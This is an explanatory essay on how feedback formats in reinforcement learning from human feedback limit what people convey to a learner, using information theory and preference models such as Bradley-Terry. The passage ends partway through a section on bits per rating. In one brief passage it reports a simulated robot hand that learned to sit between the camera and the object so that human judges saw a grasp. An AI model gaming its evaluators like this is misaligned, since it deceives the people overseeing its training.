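# How the format of feedback limits what a person can teach a learning system

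## What a feedback format is and how its information is measured

Some machine learning systems learn what people want from people's judgements of their outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn language models into assistants. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps: people evaluate outputs, a reward model learns to predict their evaluations, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for a reward function, which scores each output by how much the person wants it. Nobody knows how to write that function down for tasks such as summarising, so developers ask people for judgements instead, and choose how they may answer. A feedback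 format is the set of answers a person can give, together with what they are shown and asked. It limits both how much the system can learn from one answer and what it can learn from answers at all.

Suppose a language model summarises a newspaper article about a new bridge. The summary reads well and covers the main points, but it gives the opening year as 2012 where the article has 2021. Depending on the interface, a reader who notices the error may express the same judgement by pressing thumbs-down, giving two stars out of five, choosing a second summary over this one, highlighting "2012", or typing "the date is wrong".

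From the thumbs-down, the learner can infer only that she was dissatisfied, because clumsy prose or a missing fact would have produced the same answer. Two stars indicate how dissatisfied she was but not why, and another reader with the same opinion might have given three. If she chooses the second summary, the learner can infer that she thinks it is better, but both could be poor or both nearly perfect, and the two texts probably differ in a dozen ways besides the date. The highlight places the fault at one word and rules out the rest of the text, but it doesn't show what is wrong with that word. The year could be false, or it could be true but irrelevant. Only the typed sentence identifies the fault, and it still leaves out the correct year and how much a wrong date matters compared with an omission.

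### The main formats

Researchers have classified feedback formats in several ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists seven classes, including critique, comparisons, improvements and natural language. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions, which include whether the feedback concerns one output or several, whether the person has observed the behaviour or has to imagine it, and how many options the person chooses from.

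A rating is a score given to one output on a fixed scale. Thumbs up or down is a rating with two levels, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses ten levels. Designers choose the number of levels and can easily change it. In Metz, Lindner and colleagues' *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a software interface for studying feedback, experimenters can set the same slider to two positions or many.

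In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two outputs. Some versions allow a tie, and in a ranking the person orders a longer list. Most people in the field mean pairwise comparison when they speak of human feedback. Metz and colleagues remark that many treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences.

In a critique, the person says what is wrong or right with an output by choosing from a menu, marking a passage or writing free text. (Some reinforcement learning papers use the word for a bare good-or-bad mark, which is a two-level rating.) In a correction, the person changes the output into a better one, for example by replacing 2012 with 2021 or pushing a robot's arm onto a different path. In a demonstration, the person produces the whole behaviour from scratch. Casper and colleagues point out that corrections take a good deal of effort and depend on the evaluator's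 skill, which is one reason systems with many users tend to offer buttons.

### Entropy, mutual information and nominal capacity

The usual way to measure these differences comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. He deliberately set aside its meaning and measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could choose from. He used a logarithm so that two identical storage devices would hold twice as much information as one. With base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit.

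The nominal capacity of a format is the most bits an answer could carry if it were noiseless and all options were equally likely:

nominal capacity = log₂(number of options)

For the bridge summary, if it runs to 100 words, the arithmetic gives the following.

| Answer | Possible answers | Nominal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two summaries | 2 | 1 bit |
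| The same choice with a tie allowed | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One to five stars | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| One highlighted word | 100 | 6.64 bits |
| One highlighted passage of any length | 5,050 | 12.3 bits |
| Seventeen characters of free text ("the date is wrong") | 27¹⁷ | 81 bits |

These figures are maximums. Shannon calculated that a teletype with 32 symbols can carry at most five bits per symbol, but noted that the actual rate depends on the source feeding the machine. Likewise, the amount of information a star rating actually carries depends on how people use the scale.

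One reason for the shortfall is that people do not use all the options equally. Entropy takes account of this. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p(x) is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches log₂ n when all n outcomes are equally likely. If readers press thumbs-up nine times out of ten, the entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits, so even a perfectly reliable thumb conveys less than half its nominal bit on average. The case is realistic, since Metz and colleagues report a tendency to give more positive than negative ratings.

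The entropy of the answer is still not quite the quantity of interest, because an answer can be unpredictable without revealing anything about what the person wants. Mutual information isolates the relevant part. It is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about what the person wants once their answer is known. Write W for what the person wants and A for the answer:

I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A)

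The last term, which Shannon called the equivocation, is the average uncertainty about W that remains after the answer arrives. The mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A | W), the unpredictability of the answer minus the unpredictability that would remain if the person's wants were known.

This second form shows why a typed comment provides fewer than 81 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, which reduces seventeen characters to roughly 40 bits. Much of the remainder concerns wording, since the reader could have typed "wrong year" or "check the date" and meant the same thing. If the learner was considering eight equally likely faults and the comment identifies one, the learner gains three bits about the fault. That is still more than a thumbs-down provides, but the difference is much smaller than the table suggests.

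Noise is the other reason for the shortfall, and its effect is larger than one might expect. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits per second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong.

Mutual information also depends on what the learner already knows, so no format has a fixed value in bits. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which puts many kinds of feedback into one formal model, proposes that a learner should pick the format with the largest expected gain at that moment. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrations yielded large gains early on and then levelled off, after which comparisons were better for fine-tuning. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a small environment where a demonstrator can choose any option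 and a comparison offers only two. Changing a few parameters reverses which format is more informative, so the number of options alone does not determine how informative a format is.

### Why an answer cannot exceed the judgement or the format

Between what a person wants and what a machine learns there is a chain of steps. The person has certain wants, forms a judgement J of the output in the light of them, and turns that judgement into an answer. A theorem called the data processing inequality covers chains of this kind. If each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it, later steps can lose information about the start of the chain but cannot add any. For feedback this gives

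I(W; A) ≤ I(W; J) and I(W; A) ≤ I(J; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of options)

The left-hand bound means that an answer cannot contain more information than the person's judgment. If the reader never notices the wrong year, a text box will not help her report it. People often miss such errors. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also describe a simulated robot hand that people trained by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because that looked like grasping on the screen. More answer options would not have fixed this, but a second camera angle might have, so the definition of a format has to include what the system shows the person.

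The right-hand bound means that an answer cannot carry more information than its format allows. Even if the reader knows exactly what is wrong with the summary and why it matters, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down conveys at most one bit of that knowledge.

Information losses at different steps compound. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.15*, from an online information theory course at the Technical University of Munich, connects two noisy binary channels in series, with error rates of 10% and 20%. The first could represent a reader who misjudges which of two summaries is better 10% of the time, and the second a confusing pair of buttons that makes her press the wrong one 20% of the time. Alone, the reader would pass on 0.53 bits and the buttons 0.28. Together they give a wrong answer 26% of the time and pass on only 0.17 bits.

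Information can also be lost after the person answers. Metz and colleagues mention that written feedback can be made usable for training by running it through a sentiment classifier that outputs −1, 0 or +1. "The date is wrong" then becomes −1. This output carries at most 1.58 bits, and no later training can recover from it that the date was the problem. The inequality limits only what the learner gets from the answer. The learner can still use other sources, such as the newspaper article or the text it trained on earlier.

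It also assumes that the format does not affect the judgement J. A reader who sees a box labelled "list any factual errors" may go back to the article to check the year, and then the format has changed J itself.

### Bandwidth and expressiveness

Bandwidth is how much information a format carries, per answer or per second of the person's time. These two measures can rank formats differently. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers take about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. At that ratio, a comment has to carry more than three times as many bits as a comparison to convey more information per hour.

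A format's expressiveness is the range of distinctions it can convey, however many answers the person gives. A slider with 1,000 positions has a nominal capacity of almost ten bits, but the person can't use it to single out the date. Two buttons under the question "Is the date right?" have a capacity of one bit and let the person say whether the date is right. So a format can have high bandwidth and low expressiveness for a given purpose, or the reverse.

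Shannon's paper distinguishes noise from distortion, which need separate treatment. Noise changes a signal unpredictably, and repeating the message can make errors as rare as one likes, provided that the errors are independent. Distortion changes a signal in the same way every time, and a receiver can undo it only if no two transmitted signals produce the same received one. The thumbs-down merges "wrong date" and "clumsy prose" into one signal, so in these terms it is an irreversible distortion. If a thousand readers press it under the bridge summary, their responses give the learner strong evidence that the summary is bad but don't show why.

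If a person rates a thousand different summaries, and those with wrong dates keep getting thumbs-down while similar ones with correct dates do not, the learner may work out the pattern without anybody naming it. Information is called identifiable in a given format if a learner could in principle recover it from unlimited answers in that format. This is often more than a single answer can express.

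Metz and colleagues use "expressiveness" a little differently, to mean how well a format lets people communicate their intentions, and they suggest measuring it partly by asking users how satisfied they are. They distinguish it from informativeness, which is how much the feedback helps to update the model. This distinction is also useful when expressiveness is meant in the stricter sense, because a person can say something clearly in a format from which the learner learns almost nothing.

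### The Bradley-Terry model and the worth of one comparison

To learn from comparisons a system needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their values:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B)))

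Here v_A and v_B are the values the person places on the two outputs, and β (beta), the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person is assumed to pick the better one. When the values are equal, the formula gives 50%. As the gap between them or β grows, the probability of picking the better output approaches 100%. The formula depends only on the gap multiplied by β, so a learner that sees only choices cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

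The model makes it possible to say what one comparison is worth. Take the simplest case, in which the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely: summary A is better, or summary B is better. Its uncertainty is one bit. A reader who is right 75% of the time picks A. By Bayes' rule the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 75%, and the uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy of 0.75,

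−(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits

The comparison therefore conveys 0.19 bits. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other levels of reliability. Its second column is the gap in value that would produce each level under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

| How often the person is right | Gap in value | Uncertainty left | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
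| 50% | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The information in a comparison falls steeply as the person's accuracy drops. A person who is right 60% of the time conveys about one eighteenth as much as one who is right 90% of the time. Comparisons between outputs of similar quality, which a learner needs most when it is already fairly good, are near the top of the table, where the values are low. Prior knowledge lowers the figures further. If the learner was already 90% sure of the answer, a comparison from a reader who is right 75% of the time conveys only 0.07 bits.

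Real annotators probably fall somewhere in the middle rows. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. Two people can agree on the worse summary, so these rates don't measure accuracy directly. If every pair has a right answer and both people err independently and equally often, the rates correspond to being right 75% to 87% of the time, or about 0.2 to 0.4 bits per comparison. This conversion is rough, and it counts all disagreement as error when some surely reflects different tastes. Still, it suggests that a comparison rarely provides the full bit it nominally could. It also changes the calculation about time. If a comparison provides 0.19 bits, a comment that takes three times as long provides more information per minute once it carries more than 0.57 bits.

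Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so the frequency of mistakes over many comparisons can show how much better A is, as well as that it is better. This works only if people's mistakes follow the model. Casper and colleagues give a case where they do not. Evaluators always value A at 1. They value B at 10 on 40% of examples, but overlook its merit on the other 60% and value it at 0. Their average value for B is 4, yet they choose A 60% of the time, and a learner that applies the model concludes that A is slightly better. Evaluators would make the same choices if they valued B at 2 or 1,000 instead of 10. Comparisons are not expressive enough to convey that difference, but ratings would have been.

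Researchers disagree about which of these limits matters most. Five views each emphasize a different one: the reliability of human judgement, the number of response levels, what the format allows a person to say, how the learner interprets the answer (including which options it assumes the person chose from), and how the question shapes the answer. The views differ on whether more answers can make up for a narrow format and whether learners retain the extra information from a rich one.

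## The view that comparisons are best because people make them reliably

Supporters of comparisons think the main problem with feedback is the reliability of human judgement. People are better at saying which of two things is better than at scoring either one. Supporters accept that a choice between two summaries can carry at most one bit, while a five-star rating can carry more than twice as much, but a learner may gain more from one reliable bit than from a rating that mostly reflects the rater's habits.

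People who agree on which summary is better can still score the summaries differently. Suppose two readers both prefer summary A of the bridge article to summary B. The stricter reader would give A three stars and B two, and the more generous reader would give A five and B four. If the strict reader rates only A and the generous one rates only B, the learner receives a three for A and a four for B and wrongly ranks B higher. Either reader would choose A if asked to compare the two. A comparison needs no shared scale because each reader applies the same standard to both summaries, so it cancels out. A developer can correct for strictness by subtracting each reader's average score, but this takes many ratings per reader and fails if a reader's standard changes.

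Readers' standards seem to shift. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that people may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured the effect in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) by having workers rate 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, on a scale from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). In 37% of cases, the worker gave the term a different score the second time, and in those cases the two scores differed by 1.27 points on average. Scores differed more often after longer intervals.

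### From Thurstone to reinforcement learning

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this reasoning a statistical form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Many qualities that people judge have no natural unit. Thurstone assumed that each item nevertheless has a value, and that a person's impression of it fluctuates around that value along a bell curve. Two items that are close together will sometimes swap places in the person's mind, and the share of occasions on which they do so shows how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the model,

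P(A preferred to B) = Φ((v_A − v_B)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison. The noise supplies the missing unit, since the model measures every gap in multiples of σ.

The model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 replaces the normal function in Thurstone's model with a logistic one. This makes the calculations easier and changes the predictions little except for very lopsided preferences. The Elo system in chess uses the same idea to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

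*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method into modern reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on goals that nobody had written down as a reward function. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose one of four answers: the left was better, the right was better, they were equally good, or the contractor could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such answers, which the researchers themselves gave in less than an hour. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so the 900 answers could carry at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes.

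Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This was an observation from their work, and their experiment comparing the two formats did not test it. In that experiment, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human and supplied either error-free comparisons or error-free scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. They suspect that rewards on the robot tasks varied so much in size that the reward model had trouble predicting them. If so, comparisons can have an advantage unrelated to human reliability, because they give the learner an easier prediction problem.

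They also did not treat human comparisons as fully reliable. Their model included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however different the clips are. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so the error rate is 5% even on obvious cases, and each choice can convey at most about 0.71 bits.

Pairwise comparison was still the standard feedback format in late 2025. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes it as the format that standard RLHF uses. For their language-model experiment, Cercola and colleagues used a public dataset in which each record contains a prompt and two candidate responses. They consider standard RLHF to need too much data, but they kept pairwise comparisons and tried to choose more informative pairs.

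### Tests of comparing against scoring

People may compare two items directly, rather than by scoring each one privately and subtracting. If they do, their comparisons can be more accurate than anything derived from their scores. The data processing inequality, by which later steps cannot add information, therefore does not by itself show that asking for scores is always at least as good as asking for comparisons, even though anyone who has scores for two items can put them in order.

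Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers randomly assigned each task's 100 workers to one of two versions. In one, workers gave every item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher value, such as the older person. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong order. Two tasks, advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so for those they counted how often workers disagreed. The figures below come from a later version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

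| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
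| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, so people do not seem to compare by scoring and subtracting. For circles the difference is large, with an error rate of 6% when comparing and 17% when scoring. By the previous section's calculation for a single comparison, these rates correspond to 0.67 and 0.34 bits about which circle is bigger. In most of the other tasks the difference is only a few percentage points. Some figures changed between the two versions of the study. In the 2014 version, the error rate for distances was 46% when scoring, and comparisons had a slightly lower error rate than scoring for taglines.

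The times favour comparisons less than they appear to, because workers who compared gave fewer answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses these data, reports 630 direct comparisons and 370 derived from scores for the search results. Divided among 100 workers, that is ten pairs of images each, so a worker gave either ten comparisons or twenty scores. A comparison therefore took about 10.5 seconds and a score about 9, although comparing was still quicker per image.

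Counting wrongly ordered pairs also ignores the extra information in a score, which is the size of the difference. The researchers therefore worked out how accurately a learner could estimate the items' values from many answers in each format. They assumed normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ_c in a score and σ in a comparison, and values between −B and B. If a learner has n answers spread evenly over d items, the lowest average squared error that it can guarantee is

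- with scores: σ_c² × d/n
- with comparisons: between b₁σ² × d/n and b₂σ² × d/n

where b₁ and b₂ depend only on B and σ. Comparisons are better whenever b₂σ² is smaller than σ_c², and scores are better whenever b₁σ² is larger than σ_c². The error shrinks with n at the same rate in both formats, so the choice between them does not depend on how many answers the learner will get or how many items there are. It depends on the noise and on the range of values, and a developer can estimate the noise in a small trial with items whose values are known.

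This shows that a cut-off exists but gives only a wide range for where it lies. If B equals σ, the constants that Shah and colleagues gave in 2014 guarantee better results from comparisons only when scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and better results from scores only when scores are less than one two-hundredth as noisy. Almost any real case falls between these limits, and the 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

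Thurstone's model gives a more exact answer for items of nearly equal value. A comparison keeps only the sign of a normally distributed measurement. For estimating a small gap, the sign has 2/π, or 64%, of the precision of the full number, so it takes about 157 signs to replace 100 numbers. Comparisons are therefore better if the noise in a direct comparison has less than 64% of the variance of the difference between two separate scores. A reduction that large is plausible for tasks like the circles, where seeing two items side by side helps a good deal.

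The researchers also estimated values from the workers' actual answers. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted the matching model and compared its estimates with the truth, repeating this 100 times. The squared error was lower with comparisons than with scores for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), and nearly equal for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks. The result for distances needs some caution because it is the same in both versions of the study, even though the error rate for raw distance scores fell from 46% to 20% between them. The reported ranking from distance scores is also close to random, which is hard to reconcile with scores that put 80% of pairs in the right order.

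### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair in a list of 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons. Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, needs fewer answers. The person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best and D the worst of A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C open. An item's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

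Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases, which workers judged by how positive they were. They collected the same number of annotations in each format, about 64,000. To measure reliability, they split the annotations at random into two halves, ranked the terms separately from each half and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was widest on phrases that take some thought. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

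This is good evidence that relative judgements are more reproducible, but the two formats did not require the same work per annotation. A best-worst answer has twelve possible values (four choices of best times three of worst), so it can carry at most 3.58 bits, against 3.17 for a rating on the nine-point scale. It also requires the worker to read four terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure effort or time. If a best-worst answer took more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, best-worst annotation would save no time at a reliability of 0.95. Reproducible scores can also be consistently wrong, and this experiment had no true values to check them against.

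### Rankings

Ranking a longer list can also give more than one bit without a scale. K outputs have K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking has a nominal capacity of log₂(K!) bits. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang and others (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits, and nine have 362,880, or 18.5 bits.

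To train the reward model, the developers split each ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36, but the pairs are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already placed A above C. Judging 36 pairs separately could provide up to 36 bits, while a ranking of nine outputs can provide only slightly more than half of that. The errors are connected too. If a labeller overlooks a wrong date in one of nine summaries and ranks that summary first, the mistake may affect all eight pairs that contain it.

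Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what the splitting costs. They assumed that people rank by the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. The person picks the best of all K outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and at each step

P(pick i) = exp(v_i) / (sum of exp(v_j) over the outputs that remain)

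This is mathematically the same as forming one noisy impression of each output and sorting the outputs by it, so a single bad impression disturbs several pairs at once. One learner in the analysis fits the probability of the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into pairs and treats each pair as an independent Bradley-Terry comparison, as the InstructGPT developers did. Both learners arrive at the true values given enough rankings, but with many rankings the first learner's estimates vary less, so splitting wastes some information without introducing a bias.

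The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the model. People may also judge longer lists less reliably. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation from decision research to compare no more than seven options at a time, and the longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded that limit. Still, rankings and best-worst scaling show that the advantages of comparisons aren't limited to binary choices. Each relative judgement can carry several bits, and the person still never has to decide what a particular score means.

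### The strength of a preference

The main objection to comparisons is that a choice does not show how strong the preference is. A reader who prefers summary A because B has a clumsy comma gives the same answer as one who prefers it because B has the wrong date. A learning system that has to trade style against accuracy needs feedback showing that the wrong date matters more.

Since Thurstone, defenders of comparisons have replied that how often people choose one option over another reveals the size of the gap between the two options. If readers choose A over B 75% of the time and A over C 99% of the time, C must be further below A than B is, although no single answer shows this.

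How large a gap a preference implies depends on the noise model. If the gap behind a 75% preference counts as one unit, a 99% preference corresponds to 3.4 units in Thurstone's model and 4.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. At 99.9%, the figures are 4.6 and 6.3. It is hard to tell from the data which model is right, because 99% and 99.9% differ by only nine mistakes in a thousand choices. If people also carelessly press the wrong button 5% of the time, they never choose the better output more than 95% of the time, and a learner that uses the plain Bradley-Terry model will estimate about the same size for every large gap. This is a practical reason to allow for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

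The method fails with a person who never makes mistakes. She chooses A over B every time whether the gap is small or large, so her choices reveal only the order. (If the outputs share known features, the order can still narrow the range of possible gaps somewhat.) Shah and colleagues had to assume a limit B on the values because of the same difficulty. Without that limit, the worst-case estimation error grows without bound. This is a problem for the view that comparisons are best because they are reliable, since more reliable choices show less about the strength of a preference. The method does work with moderately noisy judges, provided the noise model is about right.

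A developer could ask people how much better A is than B. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the usual three answers (left, right or equal) with any value between 0 and 1. This records the strength of a preference directly, but it brings back a scale that people may use differently.

Response time may offer a way round this, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, a, in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in value, u. The probability of choosing it is

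1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2a, and the average decision time is (a/u) × tanh(au). With the threshold set to 1, this gives the following.

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Weight of one choice in estimating the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 |

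When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, but the decision time falls by about half. As the last column shows, a single choice adds almost nothing to an estimate of the gap when the preference is strong and the learner ignores time. To combine the two signals, the method codes a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, then divides the average choice by the average decision time. In the model, this ratio equals u/a. A learner can compute it quickly for many pairs and estimate a person's preferences from the results by ordinary linear regression.

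In simulations based on three datasets of real choices, a learner that used response times misidentified the person's favourite option less often than one that used choices alone. Response times helped when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when they were weak.

The method assumes that people need the same amount of time to take in every pair, so that any remaining differences in response time reflect the decision. This may be roughly true for products in an online shop. It is much less likely for two summaries of different lengths, where most of the time goes into reading. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with video, where people needed a while just to understand a short clip. For longer clips, the time they took to judge rose roughly in proportion to the length.

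## The view that finer rating scales carry more

Supporters of finer rating scales would rather ask people how strong their preferences are than infer it indirectly from response times. They argue that people know more about an output than whether it is good or bad, and that more response levels let them convey more of this. The reader of the bridge article may think that a summary with the wrong year is poor and that one that puts the bridge in the wrong city is worthless. If she can only give a thumbs up or down, she has to rate both summaries the same, but with stars she can give two for the wrong year and one for the wrong city.

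A learner can always turn fine ratings into coarse ones, for example by counting six or more out of ten as a thumbs-up, but not the reverse. By the data processing inequality, the coarse version never carries more information than the fine one. A ten-point scale can therefore do worse than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only if it changes how people answer, perhaps because they use the numbers inconsistently, take longer or rate fewer items. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2017) analyses a case without these problems, in which every item has a true score from 1 to 100. A scale with all 100 options is then best in theory, but the paper favours fewer in practice because of people's cognitive limits.

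### How many levels people can tell apart

In the 1950s psychologists began to treat a person making a judgment as a communication channel, with the thing judged as the input and the answer as the output. Irwin Pollack played listeners one tone at a time and had them identify its pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with fourteen they made many mistakes. As the number of tones grew, the mutual information between tone and answer rose to about 2 bits and then levelled off at about 2.5. A listener who could identify at most six tones without error would transmit roughly the same amount.

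The psychologist George Miller collected such experiments in 1956 and found similar limits for other senses.

| What people judged | Most information transmitted | Equivalent number of perfectly distinct levels |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line | 1.6 bits | 3 |
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 bits | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 bits | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 bits | 6 |
| Hue | 3.1 bits | 9 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 bits | 10 |

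The average across all the experiments was 2.6 bits, or about six and a half levels. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones would add little, and that the pitch data supported that intuition.

In most of these experiments, the number of possible answers grew with the number of stimuli, so the results can't show which of them caused the limit. Harold Hake and Wendell Garner separated the two in the pointer experiment. In one version, observers could give the position as any number from 0 to 100. In the other, they could use only the numbers of the positions that actually occurred, of which there were between 5 and 50. The results were almost the same, so the limit of 3.25 bits came from the observers' eyesight and judgement, not from the number of answers they could give.

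Extra rating levels stop helping once they outnumber the levels of quality a rater can distinguish. As a simplified case, suppose the bridge reader can perfectly distinguish six levels of summary quality, all equally common. With two buttons she conveys 1 bit, with three 1.58 bits and with six 2.58 bits. With twelve buttons, two fit each level and she picks between them at random. The entropy of her answer rises to 3.58 bits, but the added bit comes from her random choice, so the mutual information between her answer and the summary's quality stays at 2.58 bits.

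Garner applied this kind of analysis to rating scales in 1960. Transmitted information increases with the number of categories until the scale has as many as raters can tell apart, then levels off. The useful number of categories therefore depends on the material. Six may be too many for a quality that raters can barely make out, and too few for one they know well.

People can convey more information by judging several attributes. Pollack's listeners transmitted 2.5 bits when they judged pitch alone, 2.3 when they judged loudness alone, and 3.1 when they judged both, which is less than the sum of 4.8. In another experiment, listeners rated six attributes of each sound, with five possible values for each, and transmitted 7.2 bits. Miller concluded that as the number of attributes grows, people judge each one less accurately but convey more in total. By analogy, a designer would learn more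 about a summary by adding a separate scale for accuracy than by expanding a quality scale from seven points to twenty.

Tones and salt solutions are much simpler than anything a recommender system or a language model produces. In 2000, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman tested scales on more ordinary material by having 149 people rate shops or restaurants they had recently visited, using scales of 2 to 11 points and 101 points. Scales of two, three and four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and power to discriminate, and the results improved up to about seven points. Above ten points, people's answers tended to become less repeatable. According to Sparling and Sen's *Rating* (2011), the respondents nevertheless thought the 101-point scale expressed their feelings best. People can evidently feel that a scale lets them say more even when their answers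 are no more informative.

### Bits per rating

Pollack knew which tone he had played, but there is no independent measure of how much a viewer likes a film to compare with her rating. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, instead use pairs of ratings that the same person gave the same film at different times.

They define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one placed value on something. In their model, a rating depends on this preference and on passing circumstances that the system cannot observe, which might include the viewer's mood or the film she saw the day before. These circumstances supply all the noise. Writing W for the preference, as before, and R₁ and R₂ for the two ratings, the argument is that

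I(R₁; R₂) ≤ I(R₁; W)

If the preference is the only thing that connects the two ratings, then by the data processing inequality, the mutual information between them is at most the number of bits that one rating carries about the preference. A researcher can therefore calculate a lower bound on that number from observed ratings alone.

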